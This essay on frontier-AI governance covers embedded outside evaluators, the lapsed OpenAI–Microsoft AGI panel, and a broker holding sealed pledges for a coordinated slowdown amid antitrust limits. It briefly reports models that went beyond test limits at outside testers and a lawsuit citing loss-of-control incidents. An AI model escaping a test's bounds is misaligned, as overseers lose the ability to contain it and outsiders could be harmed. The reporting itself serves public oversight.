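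California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to disclose to what extent outside evaluators were involved, but not to hire any. Illinois goes further. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reports that the state's SB0315 takes effect in January 2027 and requires independent third-party audits of frontier models from January 2028. Complying with these audits won't show much willingness, because they will be mandatory. Companies' conduct in 2027 will reveal more, since they could start audits early, lobby for weaker terms, or ask Congress to override the law.

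### The panel that was to judge artificial general intelligence

OpenAI and Microsoft once agreed to let outsiders decide when OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and had rights to its technology and a share of its revenue. Some of these rights would end when OpenAI achieved AGI. Originally, OpenAI's board was to make the decision, although OpenAI would gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one.

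In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. Their revenue share would continue until the panel verified such a claim, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. This was closer to arbitration than to mediation, because the panel's verdict would trigger consequences that neither company could refuse.

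The arrangement seems to have lapsed before the panel judged anything. In April 2026 the companies announced a revised deal under which OpenAI's payments continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of what its technology achieves. This change removed the panel's main purpose, and neither company is known to have appointed anyone to it.

The panel is the best example of two AI companies accepting a third party between them, but the companies were business partners with a contract to interpret. They also found a simpler solution, a date in 2030, which can be verified without an expert because it doesn't depend on agreeing exactly what AGI is. Companies negotiating about safety could similarly choose terms that are easy to observe, although a delay measured in months would be much easier to define this way than a standard of safety.

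### Why companies agree, and what worries them

The companies most often cite credibility as their reason for letting outsiders in. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. An evaluator can see the evidence and report a conclusion. OpenAI made a similar case in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), adding that outsiders can catch things its own staff overlook. OpenAI did so before the incidents of 2026, so the companies didn't invent the argument in response to them.

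The incidents increased the pressure on OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in the week of the November announcement, citing 80 incidents that the attorney general said showed a loss of control. The lawsuit can't be the only reason for the assessments, since OpenAI had said weeks earlier that it was finalising the contracts. OpenAI links the assessments to its promises under the White House accord. Washington had also shown that it could compel developers to act. The Center for American Progress says the administration used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks.

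Some companies may hope that voluntary evaluation will prevent stricter laws. Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he would leave the policing to them, so the signatories could benefit from looking responsible. This explanation only partly fits Anthropic's conduct. The company circulated a draft federal bill that would have overridden some state laws on AI safety, but would also have let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a dangerous model, with an independent evaluator's assessment as support. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that Congress should override state laws only in return for a very strong national standard. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi argued that the bill fell far short of such a standard.

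When companies resist letting outsiders in, they mostly cite trade secrets, which would also be a difficulty for data centre inspectors. For example, METR spent about 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

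The second half of his explanation is both a safety argument and a commercial one, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more. McCandlish also said this study began well before the September pledge and was separate from it, so it doesn't directly test the terms Anthropic has since given METR.

Companies also worry about the evaluators. Staff who spend months inside one laboratory could take what they learn to another. Evaluators can be hacked, too. METR's *Updates* describe two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though METR believes it lost nothing sensitive. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that its models had gone beyond the limits of the test at two outside testing partners. A company might reasonably ask who would be liable if a tester let a model get into a stranger's computers.

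Evaluation results may also be less informative than companies and the public would like. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to know whether a result reveals much about a model outside the test setting. A developer could refuse an outside evaluation because it sincerely doubts that the verdict is worth the trouble, but it could also use that doubt as an excuse.

Liability to courts and customers is also a concern, because an honest report of a dangerous fault could become evidence in a lawsuit like California's. The companies seldom mention this, but Anthropic's decision to keep legally privileged material from METR suggests that its lawyers have thought about it.

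Delay matters because developers release new models so quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 during METR's 11-week study. If every release had to wait for an 11-week assessment, a company could release fewer than five models a year, unless the assessments overlapped. Google signed the EU code but warned that it could slow approvals and expose trade secrets. An embedded evaluator reduces the delay because it can work while the model is still in training. This may be one reason companies found the idea easier to accept than a mandatory test before release.

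### Who selects, pays and dismisses the evaluator?

AI companies almost always choose their own evaluators, which can distort the results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose four qualified groups would find a particular serious fault 80, 60, 50 and 30 per cent of the time. If a regulator picked one at random, the chance of finding the fault would be 55 per cent. A company that knew the groups' records and wanted to avoid bad findings could choose the last group and reduce that chance to 30 per cent.

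The evaluators differ in how financially independent they are of the developers. METR and Transluce take no payment from the companies for these assessments, though they accept free use of models or computing. METR has also become less dependent on any one supporter, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. The British institute uses public money. Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, is much less independent financially, because Anthropic pays it directly and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years.

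Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's own criteria require that evaluators own no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic, but it would still have something to lose from a harsh report.

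All of these outsiders have the least protection against being dismissed. OpenAI and Transluce plan to carry out a larger study in early 2027, but no law requires OpenAI to invite Transluce back. If Transluce disagrees with the company about access or redactions, it can appeal to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive Transluce's full report. This is a useful protection, but the committee is part of OpenAI's structure.

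OpenAI fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Either way, worried employees may now be more careful about talking to assessors. According to thezvi, OpenAI's terms also prevent Apollo from publishing something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

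Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency". Meta-transparency helps readers judge how far to rely on a report, but it can't replace the missing evidence. If an evaluator says that a redaction affected its conclusions, readers still don't know what was removed.

Evaluators have still reached conclusions that their hosts can't have liked. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that a risk report by Anthropic didn't adequately support its conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also judged that Anthropic's public report understated how fast the company's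 research was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic kept working with METR and gave it more access. This is the best evidence that an invited evaluator can be independent in practice, though it comes mostly from one unusually well-funded evaluator and one company.

### An evaluator is not a mediator

A company can admit an evaluator without agreeing to bargain with anyone. METR can tell Anthropic that its safeguards are weak, but Anthropic decides how to respond, and no competitor has to do anything in return. A mediator would ask what Anthropic would give up if OpenAI gave something up too, for example in an agreement to slow down. Anthropic would have to discuss its minimum terms with someone who was also talking to OpenAI.

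The terms that make evaluators acceptable could disqualify them as mediators. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but mediators are most useful when they have independent knowledge of both sides. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence so that other developers couldn't learn from it. If METR tried to mediate between Anthropic and OpenAI, each company might wonder what METR's staff had seen at the other.

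A company's refusal to let in an evaluator is equally poor evidence of whether it would accept a mediator, since it might still accept someone to host talks or draft an agreement. Meta rejected the EU code but signed the White House accord two months after the code's first anniversary, so whether it signs seems to depend on what the text requires and who is asking.

Anthropic and OpenAI also didn't need a mediator for the September pledges. Amodei made his promise in public and Altman matched it the same day. Public promises work well when each company loses little by keeping its promise, even if the other breaks its own. But each company can then decide for itself what it has promised, and by November Anthropic's version gave METR much more access than OpenAI's gave anyone. Nobody had written a common definition of "employee-level access" for both companies to sign, and a mediator could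 have done that.

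## Would rival AI developers accept a broker for an agreement to slow down?

An AI developer that slows down loses much more if its rivals carry on, which is not true of one that lets in an evaluator. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the people building American AI increasingly agreed that progress might soon have to slow, but that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. A broker could find out which companies would slow down together, and on what terms. By the start of December 2026, several developers had called for an agreement or a law that would slow all of them, but none seems to have publicly named a broker.

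### What the developers want

Anthropic's safety policy used to promise that the company would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that promise, and it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. By June it was offering to halt if its competitors verifiably did the same. The offer covered its most lucrative products, according to Lawfare. A hostile blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, calls the offer "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". A company could make this offer whether or not it was sincere, since it wouldn't have to act until someone brought the rivals together.

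OpenAI, by contrast, said in June that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

In late July, 1,224 employees of the leading laboratories signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", whose text thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Fortune (2026) quotes their view that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow the whole field deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask for a pause. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, which did not commit either company to slowing down.

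On 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". He acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult without government support. According to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026), he wanted a waiver of competition law so that rival laboratories could discuss joint limits. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the proposal within hours. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and matched a specific promise to admit embedded evaluators, but he did not say how much OpenAI would slow down or for how long.

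On 15 September Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and mentioned that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. He seems to think each company can decide for itself when to slow down. His doubt is about the agreement, so we can't tell from it what he thinks of brokers.

A company may also support or oppose a slowdown because of its place in the race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning commercially when Amodei made his proposal. If everyone stops for three months, the leader is still ahead afterward. A company in fourth place might reasonably ask for something in return, such as a shorter pause for itself, and it could ask a broker more comfortably than it could ask the leader.

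The companies have been willing to talk directly about subjects where they have less to lose. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, relaying a Bloomberg report from September, says the three companies had been discussing safety for several weeks. The talks appeared to be about cooperation on safety, not slowing development. This suggests the companies don't need a host for talks, but it is poor evidence of how they would negotiate a pause.

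### What has happened since October

On 30 November the developers mostly turned to governments. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with "speed limits" on AI that builds better AI, but called a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable". *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, reports that Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, under which each laboratory would prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. Hassabis backed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

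None of these proposals includes a broker that the companies could refuse. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei would let "a qualified agency" extend the waiting period, which would make the agency a regulator. He also said that only a law could make every company comply. If he is right, a broker could still arrange a pause among companies that were willing, but it couldn't make the others join.

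Anthropic has slowed down a little on its own. It postponed training its next model from November to January, and it now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" because the American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay could use up nearly half of a three-month lead. A compulsory 90-day wait would set a company back less than that relative to its rivals if they had to wait too. It might still help Chinese developers, which Amodei thinks are rarely more than six to 12 months behind, because two such waits add up to about six months.

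Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The releases broke no agreement, but a competitor considering a slowdown would have noticed them.

Outsiders can't easily verify Anthropic's delay either. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see the day training starts. So a company could get credit for postponing something it was never going to do on time. A broker could help by collecting each company's training schedule in a sealed file before talks began and later comparing it with what the company did.

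### How a broker could hold sealed pledges

OpenAI has already made a conditional promise to help a rival. In its charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), the company promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help it instead. But the charter didn't name anyone to decide whether a project qualified. A broker could make that decision for several companies at once.

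Suppose five companies are considering a 90-day pause. Each privately tells the broker how many others would have to pause before it would pause too. Companies A, B and C would each pause if two others did. D would pause only if all four others did, and E would never pause.

The broker starts with all five and removes any company whose condition isn't met:

1. E goes first, because it won't pause on any terms.
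2. Four companies remain, so D would have only three others with it. It wanted four, so it goes too.
3. A, B and C remain. Each has two others, which is what it asked for.

The broker can therefore announce a pause by three companies, each of which might otherwise have waited indefinitely for the other two to pause.

Now suppose C asks for three others instead of two. E and D drop out as before, but C now has only two partners, so it drops out as well. That leaves A and B with one partner each, and nobody pauses. C might have really needed three, or it might have been willing to accept two and asked for three in the hope of drawing D in. In the second case, its bluff prevents a pause it wanted.

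The broker must keep each company's conditions secret, especially if the attempt fails. If C learned that A and B were ready to pause and needed only one more company, it could hold out for better terms. A company might also worry that customers and investors would take its pledge as a sign that it was falling behind or that its models were unsafe. Anthropic has been publicly traded since 19 November, so its lawyers would have to consider whether shareholders had a right to know about a sealed pledge.

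Even a successful result reveals something about what the developers told the broker. If the broker announces that A, B and C will pause, anyone who knows the rules can work out that none of the three asked for more than two others. D and E must each have asked for four others or refused outright, because either would have been included if it had asked for three or fewer. At least one of them must have refused, because if both had asked for four, all five could have paused. Outsiders can't tell which one refused, and a careful broker wouldn't tell them.

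False promises do more damage than high demands.

| What the companies tell the broker | What the broker announces | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | A, B and C pause | A, B and C pause |
| C asks for three others | No pause | Nobody pauses |
| C promises falsely to pause with two others | A, B and C pause | A and B pause while C carries on |
| E promises falsely to pause with four others | All five pause | A, B, C and D pause while E carries on |

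If E is caught cheating, D will leave, because its condition depended on E. A, B and C still have each other, so a smaller pause can survive. If C is the cheat, though, A and B have only one partner each, and the pause collapses. Either way, the cheat may have gained several weeks before anyone found out.

The risk that at least one partner will break its word grows with the number of partners. If A thinks that each of the other two is 80 per cent likely to keep its word, and that their decisions are independent, the chance that both will is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent. D, the cautious company that insists on a wide pause, needs four partners, and on the same assumptions the chance that all four will keep their word is only about 41 per cent.

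Deposits could discourage cheating, like the guarantor's penalty in the earlier bargaining example, but they would have to be large. If continuing development in secret were worth $2 billion to a company and the broker caught half of all cheats, each company would have to deposit more than $4 billion, assuming cheats who are caught keep their gains. Few private brokers could hold such sums. Brokers would also need a way to monitor the companies' computers, and embedded evaluators might supply evidence of cheating.

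The companies could count the pledges without a trusted broker. Cryptographers have methods that let several parties calculate a joint result while each keeps its own number hidden. This would remove the risk that a broker leaks the pledges or falsely announces a pause, but it wouldn't ensure that the companies keep their pledges.

Real developers would also want conditions more specific than a count of companies. A developer might care a great deal whether Google paused and very little whether a small start-up did, so the broker would have to accept conditions that name particular rivals. The companies would also need to agree on what starts the pause. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett suggested that the trigger should be a failed test for dangerous capabilities. In one version of their scheme, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and all of them pause if any model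 fails. That auditor would have much more power than a broker who only holds sealed envelopes, because its judgement of one company's model would stop the others.

### The antitrust problem

American competition law may forbid such an agreement. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some kinds, such as price-fixing between competitors, as illegal "per se", without asking whether they did any good. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

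*AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could see a promise to slow down as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. An existing statute gives some protection to joint research projects, but the firm considers that protection only partial. The statute is better suited to companies that do research together than to companies that promise each other not to.

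A safety motive may not protect an agreement to slow down from antitrust law. In 1978 an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that cheap engineering would be unsafe. The court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. AI developers would probably reply that they wanted to limit a hazard, not protect their fees, but their argument would be similar to the one the court rejected.

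A private broker doesn't remove the antitrust problem and could make it worse. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld a finding against the retailer Toys "R" Us, which had persuaded several toy makers to limit what they sold to discount clubs. The makers didn't want to give up those sales unless their competitors did, so the retailer passed assurances between them. The court accepted that the toy makers had in effect made an agreement with each other. Sealed pledges work in much the same way, and the broker's files would give prosecutors strong evidence of an agreement.

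Customers who prove that an illegal agreement harmed them can recover three times their losses, and a single participant may have to pay the whole amount. A court also wouldn't enforce a deposit or a penalty clause in an illegal agreement, so the broker could lose its means of punishing developers that cheat.

Officials have been unsympathetic to a special antitrust exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for broad protection that would let them slow down together. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes the reply of Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, who said that regulation with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". It also quotes a friendlier remark by Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, that any laboratory with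 a concern "would get a meeting".

Critics outside government have been harsher. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse", though it also favors structured talks on safety. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the slowdown would protect Anthropic from newer competitors, and claims that METR's funding links it to people at Anthropic. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. A broker with a background in AI safety would probably face similar accusations.

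The companies don't all want the same legal protection either. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company needed no waiver for its talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He and Amodei may both be right, because exchanging safety information is much easier to defend than agreeing on limits. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. According to Mondaq's analysis, that statement probably doesn't settle anything about the pace of development or the timing of releases.

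### Would a government-approved broker be enough?

Whether rival developers would accept a broker depends on who approves it and how. Informal encouragement from officials gives little protection against antitrust liability. In 1940 the US Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had propped up the price of petrol, and said that tacit approval by government employees would not have made their scheme lawful.

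The companies could instead ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. A broker could submit the rules for sealed pledges before any company made one. A favourable letter would reduce the risk, but it wouldn't stop a state or a private customer from suing, and a later administration could take a different view. A second article in Lawfare suggests new guidance under which the agencies would judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. This guidance would help with research more clearly than with a pause.

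An act of Congress would be safer. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed letting AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Asianet Newsable reported that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. Such a law would let a broker pass on warnings, but it wouldn't cover a joint promise to stop training.

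An older statute, the Defense Production Act, might go further. It allows the president to sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and it gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. To use it for a pause, the president would have to conclude that slower AI development served national defence, which would be hard to reconcile with his administration's wish to stay ahead of China.

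Congress could also create a supervised industry body. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, said in August that Amodei and Hassabis were behind a "FINRA for AI", according to Freedom Bunker's sympathetic article about Sacks, *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). FINRA is a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. Such supervision can displace antitrust law. In 1975 the Supreme Court let the New York Stock Exchange keep fixed commissions because a federal regulator had the power to review them.

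Sacks thinks an AI version would create long queues for approval and help China win. He may be exaggerating the delay, but he is right that it would be a regulator. If Congress gave the intermediary more power, the companies would be safer from lawsuits but less free to refuse its proposals.

American approval would not protect the companies abroad either. Constantin (2026) notes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that they have nobody in Europe to ask for an equivalent waiver.

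### The Frontier Model Forum

The obvious existing candidate is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit industry body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It funds safety research and publishes guidance on testing. In 2025 its members agreed to use it to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Most of the American companies that would have to pause therefore already trust it, and it has some experience of handling what they tell it in confidence.

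The Forum would make a good host and probably a good drafter. Its engineers could define when a model's training begins, or which work counts as safety research during a pause. Anthropic exempts safety work from its 14-day wait but decides for itself what qualifies. Companies could adopt a shared definition one by one, without promising each other to slow down.

The Forum is less suitable as the keeper of sealed pledges. Its members fund it and their representatives supervise it, so a company like E could help oversee the people who knew what A, B and C had offered. Accusing a member of cheating would also be awkward for the Forum. Another limitation is that neither xAI nor any Chinese developer was among the six companies. A separate trustee with its own staff and funding could solve the first two problems, but the companies would have to trust someone new.

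Working through an industry body doesn't make an agreement lawful either. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had used a joint programme on pollution controls to delay installing the controls. The companies settled without admitting guilt. They had presented the programme as cooperation for the public good, which helps to explain why officials are wary when competitors offer to cooperate on safety.

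### What a court deadline adds

AI companies have accepted mediators in commercial disputes. The best-known example is a lawsuit that a group of authors filed against Anthropic in 2024 for copying their books. In June 2025, federal judge William Alsup ruled that training AI on books could be fair use, but that Anthropic had no right to build a library of pirated copies. He then allowed the authors to sue on behalf of many others and set a trial for December.

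Anthropic and the authors settled in August 2025 with the help of a mediator, the retired federal judge Layn Phillips. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 works, and to destroy the pirated files. American law sets damages of between $750 and $150,000 for each work when the copying is wilful, so losing at trial could have cost Anthropic from $360 million to $72 billion. A 5 per cent chance of the maximum amounts to an expected loss of $3.6 billion, more than twice the settlement.

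The judge had already convinced Anthropic that it had a problem, so the mediator didn't have to. The judge had also set a date for a jury trial. Neither side could improve its position much by waiting, and both knew roughly what would happen if they failed to agree. The court could also approve the settlement and make Anthropic pay.

Rivals can settle in the same way. Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, sued Uber in 2017 for stealing trade secrets, and the two settled on the fifth day of the trial in February 2018. Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million and promised not to use Waymo's confidential technology. The two competing developers agreed to limit what one of them could build, but only after a year in court.

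Talks about a voluntary pause have no trial date, and no judge will impose a worse result on a company that holds out. If the talks drag on for another month, each company keeps training its models in the meantime, which suits the one that is moving fastest. Confirming that a company has stopped improving its models is also much harder than confirming that it has paid $1.5 billion.

Congress could set a deadline, for example by passing a law that imposed Amodei's 90-day wait from a fixed date unless the developers first agreed on an alternative that a federal agency accepted. Even Meta would then have a reason to talk to a broker, because it could no longer refuse and carry on as before. Such a law could also protect the negotiations from antitrust claims. By the end of November, 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no such law.
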